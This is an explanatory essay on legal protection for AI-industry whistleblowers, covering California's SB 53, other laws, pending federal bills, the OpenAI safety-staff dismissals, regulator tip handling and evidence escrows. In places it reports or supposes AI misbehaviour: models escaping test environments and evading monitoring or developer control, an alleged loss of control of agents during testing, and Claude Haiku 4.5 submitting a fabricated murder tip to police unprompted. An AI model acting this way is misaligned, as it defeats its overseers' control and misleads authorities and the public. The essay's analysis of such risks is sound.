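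If better legal protection persuades more genuine sources to give their names, tips with names become more credible and tips without them become less so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 23% of tips are genuine, and that 10% of genuine sources and 1% of hoaxers will give a reporter a name that checks out. A tip with such a name then has a 75% chance of being genuine, and a tip without one has a 21% chance. If better protection persuaded 60% of genuine sources to give their names, those chances would become 95% and 11%. Some of the genuine tips without names would come from contractors, whom several of these laws don't cover.

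Whistleblower laws usually give a worker a claim after she is dismissed but seldom prevent the dismissal, and the claim may take years to resolve. So before she reports a concern, she has to guess whether a court would later agree that the law covers her, the concern, and disclosure to the person she tells.

### What California's SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It lets staff report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law itself.

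Only "covered employees" can rely on SB 53 to report a danger. These are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also do one of three things:

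- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of the law as of January 2026, criticises this threshold. Under a literal reading, a risk of 49 deaths is too small to report. A model that threatened hundreds of people through separate incidents might not qualify either, and neither would a cyberattack directed by a person, however large. LawAI worries that staff will keep quiet because nobody can calculate the harm from a new kind of AI risk with much confidence.

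SB 53 also leaves unclear who counts as a covered employee. The term could include anyone who works on information security, because stolen model weights can lead to a critical safety incident, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risks. The law requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either with workplace notices or in writing every year. An engineer who has received a written notice therefore has some evidence that her employer considered her covered.

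Reporting a breach is easier. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, already lets any employee report a suspected violation of law to a government agency, and that now includes violations of the duties SB 53 created for developers. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. An employee who knows that her company skipped a test it had promised in its framework can report that without estimating how many people might die. She could probably also report the company for falsely telling the public that a genuine report on catastrophic risk was forged, unless the company made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

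Contractors can't use either route, although LawAI notes that developers often hire them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). A California Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of contractors among the bill's amendments, along with a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In the San Francisco Public Press article *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) argues that such changes greatly weakened the protections. Winshell also reports that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, indicated in an interview that he could not recall key details of the last-minute changes.

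The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic supported it. In the law's opening findings, the legislature argues that whistleblower protection makes developers more transparent, and that the law should warn the public about the most serious risks without burdening smaller companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before legislators decide what else to do. LawAI also sees an advantage in protecting reports of danger only when they come from safety staff, because they can judge the risks best.

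These are good reasons not to let every worried employee halt a product, but weaker ones for setting a high threshold for reports to the attorney general, because a mistaken report does the company little harm unless the attorney general acts on it. Contractors who test models for a living are also as well placed to judge the risks as many employees.

### How other laws compare

The table compares the main laws. In the table, "manager" includes other people at the company with the power to deal with the problem.

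| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | Whom they can tell | Main remedies | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered employees | Catastrophic risk, breaches of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authority, manager | Damages, court orders, legal fees | Large developers must accept them internally |
| California's general law | All employees | Violations of law | Government agency, manager | Damages, court orders, penalty of up to $10,000 | No guarantee |
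| New York's general law | Employees, former employees, contractors | Violations of law, substantial and specific danger | Public body, manager | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages | No guarantee |
| Illinois's general law | Employees | Violations of law, substantial and specific danger | Public body, manager | Reinstatement, back pay, damages | No guarantee |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Almost anyone who learned of the breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | Company, authority, sometimes the public | Each country sets them | Each country decides whether to accept them |
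| US securities law | Anyone, for tips to the regulator | Securities violations, such as misleading investors | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Reinstatement, double back pay, possible award | Yes, through a lawyer |

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws that SB 53 inspired, according to Singer and colleagues. Once those laws take effect in January 2027, staff in both states will have more kinds of breaches to report under the general laws in the table.

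The EU directive dates from 2019, and each member state has put it into its own law. The AI Act extended it to cover breaches of that act from 2 August 2026. Before then, someone who reported an AI developer could rely on the directive only if the problem broke another law on its list, such as one on product safety. The directive protects employees, former staff, job applicants, contractors and shareholders, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI notes that SB 53 leaves relatives out, which could deter people in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

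The laws differ most on going to the press. LawAI found no explicit protection in SB 53 for telling the public, even when danger is imminent. New York and Illinois protect reports to public bodies and managers, but not to newspapers. The EU directive lets a worker go public if she has reported a breach to the authorities and they have not acted in time, or immediately if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. Most of the anonymous disclosures that AIWI collected reached the public through journalists, so most such sources in the US still have to rely on secrecy.

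Reporting to a regulator does not guarantee confidentiality. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, but LawAI found no requirement for the attorney general to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. Companies aren't barred from trying to identify people who use the anonymous internal channel, and if only covered employees can use it, the list of suspects may be short. The term "federal authority" in SB 53 may not include members of Congress.

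US securities law is unusual in offering whistleblowers money. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, explains that a whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects if her information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. She could receive $2 million to $6 million from a $20 million fine. But the SEC awarded $60 million in its 2025 financial year, far less than in earlier years, and Debevoise suggests closer scrutiny of claims as one reason. An SEC rule also bars anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC.

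The largest awards can exceed what most engineers would lose if they were fired, but not necessarily the value of their company shares. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. An award also gives a company's lawyers an obvious way to attack the whistleblower's motives. The award doesn't make the evidence less reliable, but a regulator will want to check that evidence as carefully as a reporter would.

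### The bills before Congress

No single federal law protects whistleblowers in every industry, and private-sector workers mostly depend on laws about particular kinds of wrongdoing. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) compares three proposals to fill the gap for AI, none of which had become law when it was written in August 2026.

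Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment also covers contractors. The Great American AI Act, a much broader draft with support from both parties, also includes whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, consider Grassley's bill the best of the three and think it is most likely to get a vote as part of the defence bill.

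Grassley's bill would protect an employee who disclosed a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. The phrase comes from a law that has protected federal employees for decades. *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008) concerned a police chief who had told the Washington Post that her force was short of officers. A federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be.

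An engineer who reported "This model scares me" would fail that test. She would have a much better case if she reported that a model had found two ways out of its test environment last week, and that Monday's test would connect it to the internet. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up. SB 53 uses almost the same wording but also requires that the danger result from a catastrophic risk, which is a much higher threshold.

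The broader standard has a drawback for companies. Staff at a frontier developer often disagree about risk, and an employee who loses an argument about a release date could describe the decision as a danger to the public. The company could still reject her advice and release the model. The standard would only bar it from punishing her for telling the authorities, provided she reasonably believed the decision was dangerous.

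### One warning under each law

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco is preparing hacking tests for a new model. On Friday she concludes that the model will probably escape its test environment during Monday's run and break into other companies' servers. Her manager refuses to postpone the run, so she writes to the state attorney general.

SB 53 probably covers her, since her job involves assessing the risk of an incident. It's less clear that the danger she sees meets the law's definition. She might put the chance of an escape at one in ten, and the chance that an escape causes more than $1 billion of damage at one in a thousand. The combined chance is one in 10,000, and it's unclear from the law whether that is a "material" risk. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 doesn't seem to have caused anything like $1 billion of damage, so even an engineer who had predicted it exactly might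 have had to argue for protection on the grounds that it could have gone much worse.

She would do better to report a breach as well. If the company's published framework promises to test such models in isolation, and Monday's run will connect this one to the internet, she can say that the company is about to violate SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from late 2026, might also help her. It accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about how securely it tested its models, and it states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint relies on California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Its claims are allegations, but reading them would give her better grounds to believe that a reckless test is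 illegal as well as dangerous.

If she worked in New York, she wouldn't need to show that 50 people might be hurt, because the general law there covers serious danger to a single person. But the danger must be to public health or safety, and a break-in at a software company may not qualify. She would have a stronger case if the model might reach a hospital's systems. New York usually expects employees to try to tell their employer first, which she has done. The Illinois law is similar, and a good-faith belief is enough.

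If she worked in Paris, she would have to connect the danger to a breach of the AI Act or another EU law. The directive covers breaches that have already happened and those that are very likely to happen. The company could reply that the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Even if a court later agreed, she could still have had reasonable grounds to believe the act applied.

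Securities law would help her only if the company had misled investors, for example by telling them that it tested every model in a sealed environment. Grassley's bill fits her warning best, because it covers national security and doesn't require that a law was broken. Sayidali and colleagues use a similar case, based on the Hugging Face attack, to argue that nobody can be sure current law would have protected an employee who gave such a warning.

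How a whistleblower words her report could decide whether the law protects her. If she writes only "Monday's run is dangerous", her report may not meet SB 53's threshold for protection. A lawyer would probably advise her to say which promise the run will break, what harm might follow and when. Those details would also give the attorney general more facts to check.

### When the document proves to be forged

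Whistleblower laws generally protect people who make honest mistakes. The usual test is reasonable belief, which requires that the whistleblower actually believed the information and that a reasonable person with her knowledge could have believed it too. A whistleblower who relied on a forged document can still meet both requirements.

Suppose a colleague sends the engineer a memo in which a director orders staff to delete failed test results. She knows that the tests failed and that the results have disappeared, so she reports the memo to the attorney general. The colleague later turns out to have forged it. The engineer probably still had reasonable cause to believe the memo, because it came from someone who could have received it and it matched what she had seen. If it had come from a stranger's anonymous account and she had forwarded it within five minutes, a court might decide that she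 lacked reasonable cause.

The notes that help others authenticate a document can therefore also protect the person who passes it on. A dated note of who sent her the document, what she checked and what still worried her is evidence that she acted reasonably. She should also share her doubts with whoever receives it. If she messaged a friend that the document looked fake and then presented it to a regulator as genuine, that message could ruin her case.

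LawAI points out that under SB 53, a covered employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous internal channel, but she needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. If she honestly passes on a forged memo without good grounds to believe it, she has used the channel properly, but she may have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and dismisses her.

Someone who knowingly files a false report has far less protection. A person who wilfully lies to a US federal agency about something important can go to prison for up to five years. In California, it is a crime to knowingly present a forged document as genuine in an official inquiry. The EU directive requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information and to provide for compensation to anyone they harm. A company or manager may also be able to sue for defamation.

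These penalties protect people from forged accusations, and they give regulators a reason to take a signed statement more seriously than an anonymous upload. They could also frighten honest sources, since a company can call any document forged. Prosecutors would have to prove that the source knew the document was false, which protects a source deceived by a colleague.

A source can also deceive a regulator with a document in which every fact is correct. Suppose the engineer read a real memo, lost access to it and retyped it from memory in the company's template. If she presents her version as the original, she is knowingly offering a false document. The company could then truthfully say that the memo is a fabrication, and few people would ask whether the results had really disappeared. If she instead labels it as her recollection and adds the date she wrote it, she is giving ordinary testimony.

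### When an insider copies confidential files

Legal protection for reporting a problem does not automatically cover copying documents about it. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from disclosing information to the listed recipients, but its whistleblower provisions do not mention taking files. An employer might accept that an engineer was entitled to report a failed test and still dismiss her for downloading 3,000 documents the night before.

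A 2016 federal law protects people from liability under trade-secrets law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This covers an engineer who sends the attorney general a test report showing a breach of SB 53. It might not cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law, and it does not cover sending the report to a newspaper. It also doesn't protect someone who broke into a system to get the file.

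In deciding whether an employee could lawfully take documents, US courts have tended to look at the details of the case. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), a discrimination case, a federal appeals court considered how the employee had obtained the documents, whom she had shown them to, why she had done so and whether she could have preserved the evidence another way. Under that approach, the engineer would have a better case if she kept one report she received in her normal work and gave it only to her lawyer than if she searched the legal department's folders and put the results on a public website.

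The EU directive is clearer. A whistleblower isn't liable for how she obtained the information she reports, unless obtaining it was itself a crime, such as hacking. She also isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed she had to disclose the information to reveal the wrongdoing. In both cases, she must meet the directive's other conditions.

Companies need some of these limits. A developer can't protect its model weights or customers' conversations if anyone who mentions safety is allowed to take them. But if the rules are vague, the developer can find a violation by almost any employee it wants to dismiss, since most people who handle sensitive files will have misplaced or overshared one at some point.

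### The three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the end of September 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

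Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, gives the researchers' accounts of what the company told them:

- Korbak said that the head of safety told him OpenAI no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. According to Korbak, the company told him, but did not put in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
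- Wang said that the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She explained that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so. A commentary by Koch and two others adds that, by her account, she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes.
- Balesni said that OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to the same commentary. He had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable to human monitors. The researchers' letter maintains that he removed sensitive details before he shared anything.

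On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied leaking concerns to The Information about the company's ability to monitor its Astra model, and denied any misconduct in their contacts with METR. They feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to limit outside evaluators' access, and wrote that colleagues were now afraid to speak up.

CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded the next day, saying a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. OpenAI told Forlini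 that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. It did not disclose the specific violations or connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might in good faith send an evaluator material he thinks it needs and still exceed what his employer allowed him to share. An employer might have a sound rule about sensitive files and enforce it most strictly against people whose work embarrasses it. OpenAI also has legitimate reasons not to publish the details, since they might include confidential research or private information about the three. But outsiders can't check its account without those details.

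Koch and his co-authors point out that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an independent evaluator. The timing looks bad, but it is weak evidence about motive, because a thorough investigation would probably have begun before the accord.

### Proving retaliation

Under SB 53, a dismissed employee has to show that her protected report was probably a contributing factor in her dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. That standard is well above "more likely than not", and it matters because the company holds most of the evidence.

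Suppose an engineer gets an excellent review in January and reports a broken safety promise to the attorney general in March. In April her manager tells a colleague that she has become "a problem since that report", and in May the company dismisses her for opening a restricted file. The timing and the manager's comment would probably be enough to shift the burden of proof to the company, which would then have to show that it would have dismissed her even without the report. It would struggle to do so if three other employees had opened the same file that month and received only a warning, but it would probably win if it had dismissed all three.

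The OpenAI researchers might not reach that comparison. Outside evaluators such as METR aren't on SB 53's list of protected recipients, so even if OpenAI dismissed Korbak because of what he told METR, that alone may not count as retaliation under the law. He would have a better claim if he had also told a manager that the company was breaking the law or creating a catastrophic risk, and could show that this contributed to his dismissal. The letter can't be the cause, since the three published it after they had lost their jobs.

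They would also have to prove what the company told them. Korbak's memory of a meeting is evidence, but OpenAI's head of safety may remember it differently. In Wang's case, the two sides seem to agree that she opened an executive's email, so a court would want to see her request to the IT department and records of how OpenAI treated others who did the same. A judge could order the company to produce those documents, but a reporter or a member of the public could not.

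In other dismissals too, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the company retaliated or had a good reason. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and warning about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. A former xAI engineer has claimed in a lawsuit that the company dismissed him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot Grok, as Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports.

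Financial penalties won't always deter retaliation. LawAI notes that the state penalty of up to $10,000 means little to a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit for damages might cost the company much more, but the employee has to pay lawyers and live without a salary in the meantime. If she wins, SB 53 lets the court order the developer to pay her legal fees.

A temporary court order could help her sooner. Under SB 53, an employee can ask for one if there is reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the rules against retaliation. The judge has to consider whether her treatment might frighten other employees into silence, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. If the order let her stay in her job during the case, she could keep answering a regulator's questions as a current employee. The company could still discipline her for unrelated misconduct.

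Debevoise advises companies to investigate complaints quickly, document what they find and consider calling in a lawyer before they cut off a whistleblower's access to their systems. That advice helps an honest employer, but the same records can also make a retaliatory dismissal look routine. An employee can protect herself by putting her concern in writing before any dispute begins and asking for written reasons if the company dismisses her. OpenAI could settle part of its own dispute without publishing anything sensitive by having a lawyer acceptable to both sides compare what Korbak sent METR with what the company had authorised him to share.

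## Lodging reports and sealed evidence with a regulator

OpenAI may never agree to let a lawyer compare what Korbak sent METR with what the company had authorised him to share. A regulator with grounds to investigate could make that comparison without the company's consent. Unlike a newspaper, it could demand both sets of records and seek penalties if the company withheld any.

A regulator therefore needs less proof that a document is authentic than a newspaper does. The newspaper must be able to defend the document in print, while the regulator needs only enough evidence to justify asking for the company's own copy. A forgery sent to a regulator should also do less damage, because a careful regulator will look for the original before accusing anyone.

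### What a regulator can demand

Suppose the engineer takes her twelve-page test report to California's attorney general. Investigators would probably begin by telling the company in writing to keep all its records about the tests. After that letter, the company couldn't easily explain a missing file as routine deletion. Anyone who destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years.

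The investigators can then issue a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony. Asking for the engineer's report by name could expose her, just as a reporter's question could, but they can ask for much more than they need. If the developer wrote 60 test reports that spring, a subpoena for all 60 doesn't reveal which one prompted it. The reports' edit histories should show whether anyone changed the one in question after the engineer saved her copy.

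Investigators can also question staff under oath, one at a time. An employee who would never call a reporter may answer truthfully when the law requires her to, and she can tell her manager that she had no choice. If she lies, she risks prosecution for perjury. The company's lawyers may want to attend. Their presence helps the company defend itself but can make a witness less frank, so she may want her own lawyer.

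A company can challenge a subpoena in court, which may take months, and each regulator can investigate only possible breaches of the laws it enforces. For example, the SEC would examine what a developer told investors about its safety tests, but could do little if the tests themselves were inadequate. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose models. An incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

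### Where the reports arrive

The European Commission's AI Office runs the EU's online reporting tool. Insiders can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents, according to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can also follow the case through a secure inbox and answer questions there without giving a name, so an official can question them much as a reporter would.

The European Commission's AI Act whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The Commission has a separate tool for complaints (Latvijas Banka, *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*). Companies that build products on someone else's model have a third channel, and they must identify themselves and sign the form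 (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*). Keeping insiders' reports apart from other complaints should make them easier to find, but an anonymous form can't confirm that the sender is an insider. The Commission's page about the tool doesn't include the number of reports received.

In California, the attorney general takes reports from employees, while the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a portal for reports of critical safety incidents, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Developers must use the portal, which is also open to the public. Under SB 53, Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The engineer should therefore go to the attorney general, who, unlike Cal OES, is also on SB 53's list of protected recipients.

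Cal OES must start publishing annual anonymised reports on incidents by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The attorney general must publish a similar summary of employees' reports. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many reports either office receives.

The SEC publishes much more. *SEC Announces 2025 Enforcement Results* (Phillips & Cohen) reports that the agency received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in its 2025 financial year, almost 19% more than the year before. About 27,000 of that year's submissions were whistleblower tips, or more than 70 a day, up from about 24,980 in 2024 (Phillips & Cohen). In the 2026 financial year, the SEC filed 348 enforcement actions (SEC, 2026) and made 65 whistleblower awards worth more than $158 million in total (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower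 Report for 2026*). Cases take years, so the awards mostly reward older tips, and dividing awards by tips doesn't give a success rate, but only a small share of tips can ever lead to a case.

The SEC may also give low priority to tips about AI safety. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, notes that the agency has consolidated field offices and disbanded some enforcement units to focus on traditional harm to investors, such as insider trading.

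### A murder tip from a machine

Regulators were struggling with the volume of tips before AI agents could submit them. The SEC reported that two people sent more than 14,000 of the whistleblower tips it received in its 2024 financial year. An AI agent could send that many in an afternoon. In July 2026, one sent a false tip to the police unprompted.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send the Philadelphia police information about unsolved killings, and filled in the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message from Anthropic's account of the incident: "I may have information regarding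 this case." The model added that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but not to submit forms.

The website's filter marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the officers who vet tips. Anthropic discovered on 28 September what had happened and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. Fortune reports that they found the tip in their records only after Anthropic told them about it.

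The filter worked this time, but that isn't very reassuring. The message reads much like what a nervous member of the public might write, so a filter strict enough to stop it will probably stop some real witnesses too. Nobody knows how many similar tips other companies' agents have sent, because police would normally have no reason to suspect that a machine wrote them. Someone trying to flood a regulator would also write better tips than this one and include attachments.

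A tip from an AI system can be true. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities* describes the complaints Anthropic faced in 2025 after one of its researchers wrote that Claude Opus 4 might contact the authorities if it believed a user was doing something seriously wrong. An AI agent working inside a developer could find a test report that someone there had falsified and send it to a regulator. An official who deleted everything written by AI would lose that tip, along with every tip from a human source who had used a chatbot to disguise their writing style.

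A regulator can easily estimate how many staff it would need to handle a flood of tips. If an official spends half an hour on each tip, 27,000 tips take 13,500 hours, or about eight people working full time for a year. Ten times as many tips would take about 80 people. Singer and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

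Regulators can make flooding harder by asking for something that a machine can't supply a thousand times. The SEC, for example, requires anonymous whistleblowers who want to qualify for an award to have a lawyer, who must check their government ID and certify to the SEC that they are real people, without naming them. A lawyer who vouched for 14,000 clients would soon attract attention. The requirement also keeps out insiders who can't find or afford a lawyer, so a regulator might instead use the check to decide which reports to read first. For the rest, an official could reply with one question about the source's workplace and read on only if the answer made sense. A chatbot could make up an answer, but the official can check a specific one against the company's records.

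### A sealed deposit by an insider

An insider may not be ready to report a problem because she thinks her company will fix it, or that nobody will believe her until something goes wrong. She could instead place her information in escrow, with a third party that releases it only when agreed conditions are met.

Suppose an employee leaves her test report with a lawyer in March and asks the lawyer to send it to the attorney general if the released model switches off its monitoring at a customer's site, or if the company dismisses her before the end of the year. In June the model switches off its monitoring at a customer's site, and the lawyer sends the report. The lawyer can confirm when she left it, that she worked at the company then, and that she left nothing else.

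The conditions for release have to be easy to judge. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, observe that real escrows usually leave the agent as little discretion as possible. They cite an addiction clinic in Denver where a patient could write a letter confessing to cocaine use, which the clinic would send if a random test found the drug. A test result is clear, but a lawyer told to "release this if the company behaves irresponsibly" would have to decide what counts as irresponsible. The engineer must also avoid any condition that the company could satisfy by paying her, because that would look like blackmail.

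Some people use a "dead man's switch", software that publishes a file if its owner stops checking in. This is risky for a whistleblower. If she spent a week in hospital, the software could publish her evidence and her name before she had decided to release either. Leaving the file with a lawyer is safer because the lawyer would phone her before releasing it.

Insiders at AI developers can already make a sealed deposit with a lawyer. They can't yet make one with a regulator, since the EU tool and California's offices are set up to read the reports they receive. A regulator would have good reason to refuse a sealed deposit. If a model injured people in June and voters learned that the attorney general had kept an unopened warning in a safe since March, few would accept the explanation that the conditions for opening it had not been met. It might be safer if the regulator held an encrypted copy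 and the lawyer held the key. The regulator could later confirm the date and, once it had the key, the contents, but it could not have acted on the warning before then because it couldn't read it.

### When developers lodge their own reports

An insider's deposit preserves only what she could see and was willing to copy. A regulator could get a much fuller collection by having the developer routinely lodge its own safety reports. When a document leaked, an official could spend an afternoon comparing it with the lodged copy, without relying on the source or the press office.

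*Memo About 'Unidentified Humanoid' Is NOT Real Department Of War Document* (Payne, 2026) shows that checking a document against public files can work well. In May 2026, an image of a supposed 1994 memo spread on X days after the US government began releasing files on UFOs. Payne searched the official release for 1994 and found one report, about a sighting by pilots over Kazakhstan, but nothing resembling the memo. The post had presented the memo as part of that release, so the search alone was strong evidence that it was fake. The memo also used a name for the department that wasn't in use in 1994.

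California already requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or to tell law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California Legislature analysis. Large developers also send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

These filings are a poor substitute for the documents themselves because they contain too little detail to check, for example, twelve pages of test results. According to the copy of the law published by Counsel Stack, an incident report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

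Most leaks would have no matching report. The law's definition of a critical safety incident, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers unauthorised access to a model's weights if someone is hurt, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, unless that happens in a test designed to provoke it. Cutting a safety test from months to days isn't an incident under this definition, and neither is a policy like Meta's on chatbots and children. If the engineer's 200 test runs were meant to tempt the model into switching off its monitoring, the four failures probably don't count either.

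An incident report can still help show that a company has contradicted itself. Suppose a developer tells Cal OES that it discovered a problem on 20 March, but a leaked email appears to show an executive discussing it on 1 March. The email may be forged or the report may be wrong, and the attorney general can ask whether the executive knew of the problem on 1 March. Reporters can't compare the two documents, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law.

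New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, will give large developers 72 hours to report an incident. That leaves a company less time to settle on a convenient version of events than a fifteen-day deadline would. But the report itself is similarly brief, so it will have the same weakness when used as a reference copy.

### Depositing every safety report, or its hash

Under a fuller system, which is still only a proposal, developers might have to lodge every finished safety report with a regulator within, say, a week. If they objected to handing over so many secrets, they could lodge only the hashes, which would tell a thief who broke into the regulator's computers very little.

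If a leaked file matched a lodged hash, that would immediately show that the company had produced the document. The lack of a match would be little evidence of forgery, since the source may have redacted or exported the file, or leaked a draft. Developers could also lodge a separate hash for each paragraph, so that one intact paragraph would be enough for a match. However, short paragraphs are easy to guess. Anyone who suspected that a paragraph said "The model failed N of 200 runs" could try every number until the hash matched, so the developer would have to add secret random text to each paragraph before hashing it and let the regulator demand that text later.

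If the regulator holds full reports, a leaked report's absence from the collection is stronger evidence of forgery, but how much stronger depends on how complete the collection is. Suppose a leaked report has an even chance of being genuine before anyone checks, and the collection contains no forgeries. The chance that a missing report is genuine then falls to about 5% if developers lodge 95% of their real reports, but only to about 38% if they lodge 40%.

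If the regulator's collection were complete, an honest developer could ask the regulator to confirm that a damaging memo was not in it, which would give readers a better reason to believe the denial than the company's word. But if the rule were only half enforced, a dishonest developer could leave out its worst report and, if it leaked, claim that it lodges everything with the regulator and that no such document is there. The rule could then increase the liar's dividend, the advantage liars gain from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake.

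The regulator would need to look for omissions and punish them. It could pick a model at random each quarter, subpoena the list of files its safety team had created, and check that every finished report had arrived. Insiders could help with very little risk. An engineer who knows a report exists could give the regulator its title and date and say the company should have lodged it.

### Reports that wait for a second one

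The engineer may also hesitate because she would be the first to speak. If she reports alone, the company can call her mistaken or bitter. That becomes much harder if three colleagues report the same thing, but she doesn't know whether they will, and each of them may be waiting for the same reason.

Ayres and Unkovic proposed a remedy, mainly for sexual harassment at universities. A person lodges an allegation with a trusted agent, who forwards it only when someone else has made a similar allegation against the same person. People who lodge allegations don't know whether they are the first, but they know that the authorities won't hear from them alone. An engineer who isn't sure that a shortened test broke any rule might also find it easier to lodge a report this way than to accuse her employer, since it will go forward only if a colleague has reported a similar concern.

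A matching escrow can also produce better evidence. Once a newspaper has printed an allegation, later accusers may copy its details, even unintentionally. People who deposit in secret can't copy one another unless they have talked. If two engineers both write that the model failed 4 of 200 runs, and they haven't discussed it, each account strongly corroborates the other. Depositors can also record answers to the questions a lawyer would ask, while their memories are fresh.

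Ayres and Unkovic simulated the effect with figures they gathered informally from professors and students. They assumed that 10% of victims would complain directly if there were no escrow. With an escrow, 5% of those victims would deposit an allegation instead, and so would 15% of the victims who would otherwise have stayed silent. In the simulation, the escrow raised the chance that a harasser would face an investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%. About 74% of deposits were never matched, and this rose to 97% when the rule required three allegations instead of two.

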